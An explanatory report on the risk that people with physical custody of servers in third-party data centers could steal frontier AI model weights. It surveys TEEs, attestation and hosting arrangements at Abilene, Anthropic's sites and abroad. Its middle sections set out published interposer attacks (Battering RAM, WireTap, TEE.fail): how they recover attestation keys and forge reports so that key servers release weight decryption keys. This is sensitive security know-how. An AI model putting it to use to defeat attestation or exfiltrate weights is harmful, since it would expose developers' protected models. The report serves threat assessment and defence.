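# Who can physically tamper with servers in third-party data centers

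## What does it mean to run a model in someone else's data center?

A data center is a building that supplies servers with power, cooling and network connections. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, run much of their work in data centers that other companies own, staff and repair. They keep their model weights there, the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

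Encryption protects stored weights well, but running a model takes arithmetic on the weights themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that methods for computing on encrypted data are still too immature for models of this size. So the weights have to be readable somewhere inside a machine that someone else holds. Chipmakers sell hardware meant to hide the weights even inside that machine. Since 2025, researchers have shown that a cheap device fitted between a server's processor and its memory can defeat that hardware, though only someone who can open the machine can fit it.

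There are two kinds of control over a server, and a person can have one without the other. Host software control is control of the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a server. A cloud engineer can have it from another continent. Physical custody is the ability to touch, open, move or replace the machine, which a technician can have without a password.

### Who has custody of a server

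The landlord owns the land, and sometimes the building and its substation. The operator runs the data center and decides who comes in, so its guards and engineers have standing access to the rooms where the servers run. A cloud provider rents out computing on the servers and controls their host software. It often owns the servers too, though a finance company or the developer may own them instead. The owner decides who repairs a server and where it goes at the end of its life.

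Other parties have custody of servers for hours or days. Maintenance contractors open machines to replace failed parts, and shippers hold servers and spares before they arrive and after they leave. In colocation, where several companies keep their own servers in one building, a neighboring tenant has no right to touch anyone else's rack but has a legitimate reason to be on the premises. The operator's "remote hands", staff or contractors who do physical work on a tenant's machines at its request, may handle equipment for neighboring tenants too.

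Five companies share the main roles at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses to train and run models. Lancium, an energy and land developer, owns the wider campus and leases part of it to Crusoe, a data center builder, according to the city's development corporation, DCOA (2025). Crusoe (2024) announced that it would own and develop the data center. According to BTW Media, Lancium manages the energy infrastructure, and Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data center.

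Oracle owns the chips in the servers at the Abilene site and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile compiled from satellite images, filings and company statements. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia hardware in June 2025, and the site runs on Oracle's cloud, as Crusoe (2025) reported when the first phase opened. By November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all eight buildings were working, with about as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100 chips.

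Crusoe (2026) announced two more buildings for Microsoft, with their own power plant, beside the existing ones. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had declined to take up that project. Microsoft will therefore share a site and a builder with OpenAI, but not a server room.

The division is less clear among the people who work inside the data center. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, found Oracle advertising for at least 35 data center technicians at Abilene, along with three site leads and a physical security manager. OpenAI's job listing *Datacenter Networking Technician, AI Compute Deployment* shows that it also recruits for its Stargate sites. A company can therefore have people with tools inside a building it doesn't own any part of. Whoever drove the racks to Texas also had custody of them on the way.

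### The hardware meant to keep the host out

On an ordinary cloud server, whoever runs the hypervisor can read everything in a customer's virtual machine. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) observe in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's protective hardware, that cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and network segmentation. These are rules for staff and don't limit the hypervisor's access to memory. A developer who rents such a server has little reason to worry about special devices on the memory bus, since the host can copy the model's weights with software.

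A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that encrypts a program's memory and shields it from the rest of the machine. In current server chips, the protected program is usually a whole virtual machine. The hypervisor still starts it, schedules it and can switch it off, but can't decrypt its memory, and the hardware detects software attempts to swap or remap that memory. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. On a server with TDX and Nvidia's recent Blackwell GPUs, the protected zone includes the processor, the GPUs and the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

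Memory encryption hides data when it leaves the processor chip. Inside the chip, the data is plain text. An encryption engine in the chip's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that the hypervisor cannot read. Intel and AMD use the AES cipher in a mode that mixes in the memory address. For a block of plain text P at address a, under key K, the ciphertext is C = E(K, a, P). The same data therefore encrypts differently at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so if a program writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the wires twice.

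That repetition limits what the encryption can protect. In a technical paper on its memory protections, Intel (2026) claims confidentiality only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, such as a thief who pulls a memory module out of a server. An attacker who watches the ciphertext change can build a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which data. Intel rates its confidentiality protection against physical attacks as "partial" and offers no protection against replay, in which an attacker puts old ciphertext back.

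Attestation is a signed statement from a processor about which code it runs in a TEE. A small separate processor inside AMD's chips takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the virtual machine as it starts, then signs a report with an attestation key that traces back to values set in the chip at the factory. A remote verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The report identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is any good. It can be trusted only while the attestation key stays secret, because anyone who extracts the key can forge reports. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who obtained the secret from which the keys derive by chaining firmware flaws in first-generation SEV-SNP chips, without any device on the memory bus.

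With key release, the developer keeps the key that decrypts the weights on a key server, which sends it only to a machine that has passed attestation.

An interposer is a device placed between a processor and a memory module that reads or alters the traffic between them. Memory modules plug into slots on the server's main board, so an interposer can be fitted between a module and its slot. Because the memory is encrypted, an attacker using the device gets ciphertext rather than the model's weights. The attacker can still observe that ciphertext over time on a running machine or interfere with it, as researchers did in the WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks.

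### The path of a weight file

The route below is the one that vendors and researchers describe for a model under full protection.

A model run in someone else's data center is first stored on that data center's drives. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the chipmaker's reference design, the model's owner distributes only encrypted files and sets the policy for releasing the key. A contractor who swaps a failed disk or a shipper who carries old drives away can therefore take the file but can't read it without the key.

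Next, the server requests that key. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence in a system built from an Intel processor and an Nvidia H200 GPU. The hardware measures the firmware, the firmware measures the operating system, and a module in the operating system requests a report from the GPU. These reports go to an attestation service that runs in its own TEE. The module then fingerprints the AI program, and the service sends the decryption keys only if that fingerprint also fits the policy. A developer can keep the key server in its own building, beyond the reach of anyone at the data center, but the attestation key stays in the data center server's processor, and the released decryption key ends up in that server too.

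The machine then decrypts the weights, which are plain text inside the processor. In the memory modules they are encrypted again, this time with the processor's memory key. An interposer is a device fitted to the wires between the processor and the memory modules. The operator's or cloud provider's technicians, remote hands, and repair contractors may all open servers as part of their normal work. A shipper could fit an interposer before the server is first switched on. A neighboring tenant would first have to get into someone else's rack, and a landlord whose work doesn't involve the server rooms would first have to get into the room.

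Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that avoids this step. Only the GPU can obtain the key, and the processor forwards ciphertext it cannot read, so the weights would never depend on the processor's memory key for protection. However, Nvidia's confidential GPUs need a TEE on the host processor, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the performance and cost of confidential inference.

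In the more common design, the processor re-encrypts the weights with a key it has agreed on with the GPU. It then sends them to the GPU through a "bounce buffer", an area of unprotected memory that holds only ciphertext. The cipher on this link also detects changes to the data, which ordinary memory encryption does not. Someone with custody of the server who tapped the link would get nothing readable.

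The weights finally reach the GPU's own memory, and papers disagree about whether they are encrypted there. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing the theft of weights from GPUs, says they are unencrypted on both Hopper, the generation of the H100, and its successor Blackwell, because every pass through the model needs them at full speed. Access controls still stop unauthorized code from reading them. *Confidential LLM Inference* agrees about the H100 but says the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts its memory. No cloud company offered the B100 in its confidential mode at the time, so that claim did not come from a test. *CloakLM* is more recent and gives an engineering reason, and a cautious developer would assume the weights are unencrypted.

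The plain text in the GPU's memory is still hard to reach by hand, because the manufacturer mounts that memory in the same package as the GPU, with no slot between them. A thief would have to attack the package itself, which requires a laboratory and can't be done during a maintenance visit. The wires to the processor's memory modules are far more exposed, although they carry only ciphertext.

### Distrusted with the software, trusted with the machine

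AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* and Intel's *TEE.fail*, both dated October 28, 2025, place interposer attacks outside what the companies' products defend against. NVIDIA likewise says its reference design does not cover physical attacks. Some systems built on these chips assume more protection than this. Schambach and colleagues meant theirs to withstand an attacker who can physically probe memory, but it relies on Intel's TDX and has the same limits.

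Asad and colleagues explain that this exclusion puts the customer in an odd position. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a hostile hypervisor, but it still relies on whoever physically hosts the running machine not to carry out invasive attacks on it. In today's clouds, the same company typically runs the hypervisor and hosts the machine, so the customer has to trust that company with the hardware while distrusting it with the software.

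The same employee can also be trusted or untrusted, depending on whether the server is running. In the primer, a technician who handles a switched-off server counts as untrusted, and the design is meant to withstand tampering by him. If he is allowed near the server while it runs, the design depends on his good behavior or on his employer's ability to enforce it.

Asad and colleagues argue that the recent interposer attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model, the list of attackers a product is built to resist. That is a fair account of what AMD promised, but it doesn't reduce the customer's exposure. The physical host still has to keep attackers away from the machine. AMD has begun to address some physical attacks, and its current firmware checks at startup for one kind of memory tampering and reports in the attestation that the check ran.

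At Abilene, Oracle runs the cloud and Crusoe operates the building. A customer relying on a TEE there would have to trust both companies, and every contractor either one lets in, not to tamper with the machines. Of these parties, the TEE was designed to keep out only Oracle.

Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that an attestation doesn't identify who operates the hardware. It can show that a genuine chip is running the expected code, but a valid attestation from a guarded cloud facility would look the same as one from a stranger's garage. The developer has to find out by other means which of the two it is dealing with.

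## What must an attacker do to the machine for an interposer attack to work?

To fit an interposer, someone has to open the server, take out a memory module and put it back with the interposer between the module and its slot. On an ordinary server, they have to switch the machine off first. The attacks published so far also require control of the server's software while they run. Researchers demonstrated three of them, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in September and October 2025.

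Tapping a server's memory used to be expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes spying on a protected program by watching which memory addresses it used. In a 2026 conference poster, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, the team behind TEE.fail, put the cost of the equipment for that attack at around $170,000. Their own equipment cost less than $1,000, and a hobbyist could buy the parts secondhand.

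### Battering RAM moves data to the wrong place

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM interposer for less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It is a small circuit board with a microcomputer on it. It normally passes signals through unchanged, but on command it alters the address signals so that two different addresses lead to the same memory cells.

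Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), a comparison by a maker of test instruments, describes how an attacker can read a protected program's data. The attacker copies ciphertext that the program has written, then starts a protected program of their own and puts the copied ciphertext into its memory. The processor never checks whether ciphertext has moved, so it decrypts the victim's data for the attacker's program.

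The researchers used this to read plain text from Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects part of a program (an "enclave") rather than a whole virtual machine. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they attacked attestation instead. They recorded the encrypted fingerprint of a legitimate virtual machine and put it back while an altered virtual machine was starting. AMD's security processor then signed a report that identified the altered machine as the legitimate one.

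AMD and Intel added firmware defenses after the same team's 2024 BadRAM attack. Battering RAM gets past them because the board behaves normally until the startup checks end. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks, describes Battering RAM as defeating these defenses with about $50 of hardware and limited physical access.

Once the board is in place, the attacker can steal data remotely and needn't come back, as Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* notes. The board stays in the slot, where the next person to open the server could find it, and a well-run data center would have a record of the restart, so KU Leuven's description of the attack as leaving no trace can hardly apply to the hardware. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers published all the technical information needed to build the board, so building one takes little original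 work.

### WireTap and TEE.fail only listen

WireTap and TEE.fail, both by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, use interposers that leave the traffic unaltered and copy it to a logic analyzer, an instrument that records fast digital signals. According to Kaspersky, the WireTap team spent about half its budget on an analyzer some 25 years old. The analyzer was too slow for a modern server, so the team slowed down the server's memory.

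Both attacks exploit the repetition in the memory encryption. The poster by Chuang and colleagues shows how this exposes a signing key. To sign an attestation, the processor multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret one-time number, k. The software first computes a table of multiples of the point, then splits k into w-bit pieces and looks up one of 2^w table entries for each piece. An attacker who has recorded the encrypted table as it was written to memory can recognize each entry when the processor reads it back, and each recognized entry reveals w bits of k.

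A signature of this type contains two public numbers, r and s, related by s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n, where h is the fingerprint of the message, n is a published constant, d is the private key and k is a secret number used to make the signature. An attacker who knows k can use standard arithmetic to solve for d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n. TEE.fail recovered the private key from a single signature.

WireTap did this on servers with DDR4, the older generation of memory modules. Intel lists only its third-generation Xeon processors as affected by WireTap and Battering RAM. TEE.fail moved the attack to DDR5, and Intel lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as affected. TEE.fail matters most for AI servers because Intel processors with TDX use DDR5. However, the teams worked on Intel and AMD machines with plug-in memory. A server with its memory soldered to the board has no slot for an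 interposer.

Before TEE.fail appeared, Keysight reported that Intel believed an optional integrity mode in TDX systems addressed the underlying flaw. Such a mode can help against Battering RAM, which puts data where it doesn't belong, but an integrity check can't detect a device that only reads data.

Chuang and colleagues took a fully updated Intel machine and extracted the key that certifies its attestation keys. They could use it to create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

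The result on AMD's newest server processors was narrower. The team took signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside a protected virtual machine, but the poster does not report the theft of AMD's own attestation key. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it does not stop someone from reading the ciphertext off the wires.

### Why the attacker needs the software too

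The interposer covers a small part of a server's memory. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, and the TEE.fail equipment could monitor only one channel, which is half of one DDR5 module. Chuang and colleagues therefore modified the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so that the data they wanted was stored on the module they were monitoring. They also had to make the processor fetch that data from memory instead of its internal cache, and control the protected program's execution closely enough to match it with the recording.

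Battering RAM needs software access for other reasons. The attacker has to switch the board at the right moment and run their own program or virtual machine on the same server. Kaspersky notes that WireTap and Battering RAM both assume an attacker with full access to the server's software as well as its hardware. That assumption is fair for research on TEEs, but it rules out many of the people who could physically reach a server.

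| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory generation | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment cost | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Presence at the machine | One visit, then remote work | Equipment stays connected until the attacker has the key | Equipment stays connected until the attacker has the key |
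| Power-down | To fit the board | To fit the interposer | To fit the interposer |
| Host software control | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Traces | A restart, and a board left in the slot | A restart, and instruments wired to an open server during the attack | A restart, and instruments wired to an open server during the attack |
| What the attacker gets | Plain text from SGX; a false attestation for an altered AMD virtual machine | SGX attestation key | Key that certifies Intel attestation keys; keys from software inside an AMD virtual machine |

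### How long the attacker needs

The reported times for these attacks measure different things. The WireTap team extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, but the interposer was already in place. The Ritual employee's essay gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail without stating when the timing starts or ends. A three-minute figure for TEE.fail also circulates, which is consistent with the 15-minute figure only if the two cover different parts of the attack.

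None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how long a whole visit takes, because the attacker also has to shut the server down, open it, fit the device, connect the analyzer and start the machine with the modified software. Some work happens beforehand, such as finding out how that type of server spreads data across its modules. The work that must be done at the rack could still plausibly fit into a long maintenance job.

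Equipment size is less of an obstacle than it was, since a version of the TEE.fail setup fits in a briefcase. The same essay still calls such an attack "loud" because someone has to get the equipment past guards and biometric checks, install it and retrieve the data, and several people may know about it. This argument is convincing for strangers but less so for technicians, who pass the guards every day and carry tools. A technician would still have to explain an open server with an analyzer wired to it. Battering RAM's board avoids that problem, but the published version fits only DDR4, so an attacker targeting a current Intel server with TDX still needs the analyzer, which has to stay connected.

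### What a thief of model weights would get

An interposer on the processor's memory can't reach the GPU's own memory, so at most an attacker could capture the weights as ciphertext on their way to the GPU. Recovering the weights from that ciphertext with the TEE.fail method would be very hard. Intel describes the method as a dictionary for "low entropy" data, meaning data with few likely values. A 16-byte block of memory holds eight 16-bit weights, so it has 2^128 possible values. The dictionary works for a small table of multiples, but it would be hopeless for hundreds of billions of weights.

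It makes more sense to steal a key. Chuang and colleagues did this on Secret Network, a blockchain system that keeps its master key inside SGX. They read one machine's private key from the memory traffic of the protected program and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, without attacking attestation. An attacker could conceivably steal the key that decrypts a model's weights in a similar way after that key is released, depending on how the developer's software handles it.

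An attacker can use the attestation key against a much wider range of systems. With it, they can sign a report that lists the code the developer expects while the machine runs different code with no protection. The developer's key server then sends the weights' decryption key to a machine whose owner can read everything in its memory.

The developer may also ask for an attestation from the GPU. TEE.fail passed that check by presenting a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as its own. This worked because nothing tied the GPU's report to a particular processor. The protected software normally requests that report, but an attacker who forges the processor's attestation doesn't need to run the software and can supply a GPU report from anywhere.

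The team tried this on two applications built on dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain company Phala Network for running applications under TDX. One hosts programming notebooks, and the other provides a front end to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection. Neither test involved a frontier developer's key server, which may have stricter rules.

### The attacker who uses their own machine

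The stolen attestation key can come from a server other than the developer's. Every Intel processor has its own key, so a theft compromises the identity of only one machine, as Keysight points out. But a remote verifier cannot tell that a thief signed the report. If the key server accepts any genuine, up-to-date processor, an attacker can buy a server and extract its key at home, with no guards or time pressure, and never go near the developer's data center.

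Some attackers may not need to steal a key. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for tying attestations to organizations, describes a relay attack on schemes that check an organization's certificates separately from the attestation. The attacker starts a TEE on a machine they can tamper with and obtains a genuine attestation. They then present it with certificates that a reputable organization has published, and the verifier does not detect that the attestation and certificates belong to different machines. The paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025) finds that standard attestation gives a remote verifier no independent way to detect such relaying.

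The home attacker still needs the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key server. The weights may be easier to get, since a contractor could carry them out on a failed disk. He can't decrypt them unless the key server releases the key to him. Getting the key would be harder if the server answered requests only from the developer's private network than if it were open to the internet.

This shortcut is most dangerous for blockchain networks that let anyone join with a valid attestation. *Mind the Gap*, an article by Flashbots, which runs such services, argues that it barely matters to a business renting from a large cloud provider, because the business knows its provider, has a contract and can check network addresses. A frontier developer is in a similar position, as long as its key server uses this knowledge. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only listed processors in secure locations.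 An attacker would then have to extract the key from one of the listed machines.

A stolen key also remains useful after the thief removes the equipment. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting a machine's attestation identity at deployment so that any key stolen earlier stops working. This reset does not fix the memory encryption. Intel told the TEE.fail team that an update cannot change the encryption engine in current processors, and AMD plans no mitigation. Servers already installed will remain vulnerable to this kind of attack until their owners replace them.

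No one is publicly known to have used an interposer attack on a TEE outside research. In research, WireTap joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation, and TEE.fail attacked a non-production copy of BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks on the Ethereum blockchain. Kaspersky considered real-world use unlikely because the data would have to be extremely valuable to justify tampering with hardware, but frontier model weights may well be that valuable. The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it would be for most crimes, because a key server that accepted a forged attestation would record an ordinary, successful request.

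### Custody and control

To attack a particular server with an interposer, a person or company needs physical custody of it and control of its host software. With both, they can attempt any of the three attacks on suitable hardware. An attacker who has only one needs an accomplice or a way to get the other.

A lone technician can open the machine and fit the interposer, but he usually has no administrator's login to the host. In principle he could start the server with his own software, because attestation of the protected virtual machine doesn't cover the host's operating system. But that would take the server out of service, and the cloud provider would have reason to ask why. He would have a better chance with a server that is awaiting repair or in storage, because nobody expects it to be working. A cloud engineer who works remotely has the login but no physical access to the machine.

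A data center operator that also runs the cloud has both physical custody of the servers and control of their host software. Flashbots treats the manager of the host software and the provider of the hardware as separate roles, but in an ordinary cloud one company often fills both. In colocation, a tenant that runs its own servers normally controls the software, and the operator has only custody. At Abilene, Oracle could have both without help from Crusoe, since it runs the cloud and recruits its own technicians. To control the software, Crusoe would need someone inside Oracle or a way into Oracle's systems.

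Physical access and administrator access can come from different people and, in some attacks, at different times. With Battering RAM, a technician could fit the board and an administrator elsewhere could use it weeks later. TEE.fail requires closer cooperation, because the software has to steer the protected program while the analyzer records.

Researchers at KU Leuven say that attackers could reach a server's main board through data center maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, like that revealed by former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden. Maintenance staff would usually still need to break into the host software. A government with legal power over a company that runs both the building and the cloud could order it to provide both physical access to the server and control of its host software.

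## Where do frontier developers run their models, and who shares the building?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent most of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips that their parent companies own. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to SpaceX, which has its own data centers and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

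The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power each developer used in December 2025, in the equivalent of Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Developer | Computing power | Who owns the chips | Who works on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly cloud providers, such as Oracle at Abilene | Crusoe and Oracle at Abilene |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | Not part of Epoch AI's estimates |
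| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Cloud providers, SpaceX and leasing companies | The cloud or partner that runs each site |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta | Not part of Epoch AI's estimates |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX | Not part of Epoch AI's estimates |

The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because Epoch AI doesn't know how the two companies divide their chips between their AI labs, cloud customers and other products. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

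Owning the chips also doesn't determine who handles them. Google could employ its own technicians in one building and rely on a landlord's in another. But in their own fleets, Google and Meta do avoid having a separate hardware owner with its own interests.

OpenAI's data centers had about 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. As of November 2026, Abilene has roughly a million H100 equivalents, more than half the computing power OpenAI used across all sites at the end of 2025. But the company also rents servers from Microsoft and other cloud providers, so a list of everyone who works at Abilene would include only some of the people who could physically tamper with the servers OpenAI uses.

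### Anthropic's landlords

Anthropic had to describe its hosting to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). The amended prospectus of November 2 put its total purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

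Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, invest in it and buy its products. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and "gain insight" into its business. The warning is about commercial rivalry, not stolen weights. But a cloud provider that also runs the building controls both the host software and physical access to the machines, and an interposer attack requires both.

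The largest cloud providers also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through services they host themselves, as Epoch AI notes in its data on chip owners. Their machines need a copy of the model weights to run these services.

Less familiar companies also have a large share of the work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the commitments in a draft of the prospectus, including $31 billion to Microsoft and up to $86 billion to Nscale and Lambda, which specialize in renting out GPUs.

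SpaceX is the most unusual of Anthropic's hosts because it owns a rival developer. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals with it for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, on Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. Cape Fear Advisors counts two agreements in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and could end on 90 days' notice. If they end, SpaceX keeps the servers, so Anthropic has to be sure that no readable data is left on the drives.

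Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing under short-term commitments, which cost it much more than long-term ones. Short rentals give a developer less time to examine a host. The developer may also get machines that another customer used last month, which could still contain a device that someone installed during that rental.

To reduce its dependence on competitors, Anthropic created a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and manage the buildings day to day, although Forlini describes the program as "essentially standing up its own data centers". Anthropic leases the computing hardware for $125.2 billion over five years. The first data center in the program opened in 2026, and the prospectus lists Fluidstack, a cloud company, as a provider of development and operations services.

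Epoch AI has traced the ownership of data centers that house TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, and of the equipment inside. A separate investment vehicle owns the racks and leases them to Anthropic. Fluidstack rents the data centers, and five other companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of them. A technician working on the racks could be employed by Fluidstack or one of its contractors.

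This arrangement is probably safer against an interposer attack than renting from a cloud that runs its own buildings. If Anthropic runs the software on the servers it leases, the partner's staff have physical custody of the servers but don't control the host software.

Anthropic has built software that assigns work to four families of chips across its different clouds, which lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. But if the same model runs in several clouds, a thief can target the copy at the worst-guarded site, however well the others are protected.

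### Why inference travels and training need not

Inference, the work of answering users' requests, has to be fast. Running it near users improves performance and saves bandwidth, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Users don't wait for training runs, so a developer can train wherever it finds enough power.

A developer can keep training in the United States without making its products slower, or move it to a country with cheap energy and few obstacles to building. Brookings counts both among the attractions of the Gulf, along with sovereign wealth funds that invest in AI companies. In parts of the United States, new data centers can wait years for a grid connection, and some counties have stopped approving them.

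Brookings considers the risks abroad especially serious at sites that develop models, including those that run inference for research. That makes sense for sabotage and theft of research secrets. But training models only in the developer's home country protects the weights less than it seems to, because a cluster needs a complete copy of a model to run it. An inference site in Asia or Europe therefore holds the model that the training site produced, perhaps in compressed form. The developer can still keep its unreleased models at home.

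Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027, but it also cites a 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. If McKinsey is right, more of the servers that hold model weights will be in places chosen because they are close to users.

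### The sites abroad

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers there. The same month, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it, much as Oracle runs the machines at Abilene. The plan did not establish whether the cluster would hold OpenAI's newest weights.

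Brookings expects the risk at a data center to depend on whether an American cloud company or a foreign company runs it, what work is done there, and how closely the host country's aims match those of the United States. Host governments may also have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how a site runs. A data center is expensive to replace, so a developer that comes to distrust its host can't leave quickly.

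Data centers in the Gulf can also become military targets. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The strikes cut power and damaged the structures, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Brookings does not report whether any frontier model was running in them. Repairs after such an attack would also weaken control over who touches the servers, because an operator in a hurry has to let in outside crews and accept spare parts from any available source.

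The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on new facilities in Southeast Asian markets where American companies are also looking for space. The trade outlet Forkast lists a deal with Volta, a seven-month-old startup, as Anthropic's foothold in Europe. Bloomberg named Anthropic as the customer, but the report is unconfirmed. Volta is so new that it has little record of running a secure building.

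Ownership data can't identify the remaining locations, because Epoch AI's figures assign chips to the companies that own them, and a company may put its chips in another country. Some overseas sites probably do hold frontier weights. Brookings notes that data centers abroad already play an important part in delivering AI services, and a data center needs a copy of a model to run it. Establishing from outside which sites hold which models is much harder.

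### The tenant one rack away

In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) write that the danger may come from another customer in the same room. Sara Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Tal Feldman built AI tools for federal agencies.

Colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide, they write, and about a fifth of global computing capacity. American and Chinese companies want space in the same Asian markets, where almost none is vacant, so tenants have little choice. Landlords rarely reveal who else is on the floor. An American company could therefore, they argue, be training its most advanced models one rack away from a tenant that has to obey China's intelligence laws. That tenant, or a technician with regular access, could plant a spying device nearby or swap a component for an altered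 one.

The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears. It is a share of buildings, so a small facility with a few hundred racks counts as much as a gigawatt campus. Shah and Feldman also don't define "public". If they mean data centers open to outside customers, the figure is close to true by definition, because colocation providers rent space to outside customers.

The capacity figure is more useful, and it suggests the opposite. If colocation has a fifth of the world's computing capacity, four fifths is elsewhere. But the figure covers all computing, from a bank's payment servers to AI clusters. Neither figure measures how often a frontier developer shares a building with another tenant, let alone a Chinese one.

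Shah and Feldman's one concrete case is a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024 for fear that its owner would watch the base. The case is evidence that the US government takes nearby Chinese equipment seriously, but no tenant had tampered with another tenant's server. They name no building in which a frontier developer and a Chinese company share a floor.

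The largest clusters appear to have whole buildings to themselves. At Abilene, OpenAI's work fills eight buildings, and Microsoft is getting separate ones. The Anthropic-Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, is too large for anyone to rent by the rack. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, it had 1.1 gigawatts of capacity in May 2026 and was then the largest site in Epoch AI's database. That is more than half of OpenAI's worldwide capacity at the end of 2025.

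Anthropic's newer projects follow the same pattern. Anthropic describes the Anthropic Direct buildings as dedicated facilities. In August 2026 it announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic, at first mainly in the United States. Funds that Macquarie manages will own the company together with GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves. Macquarie (2026) describes each site as "purpose-built" for Anthropic. However, the announcement calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", which means the main tenant but not necessarily the only one.

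The word "colocation" can also wrongly suggest that a developer shares space with other tenants, since colocation providers lease entire halls and buildings as well as single racks. Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a US colocation provider's power contract, which suggests that it is a large customer with a lot of space. Public lists of sites don't establish whether tenants share a building either. Epoch AI treats neighboring buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator, so two unrelated tenants of the same operator could appear as a single site.

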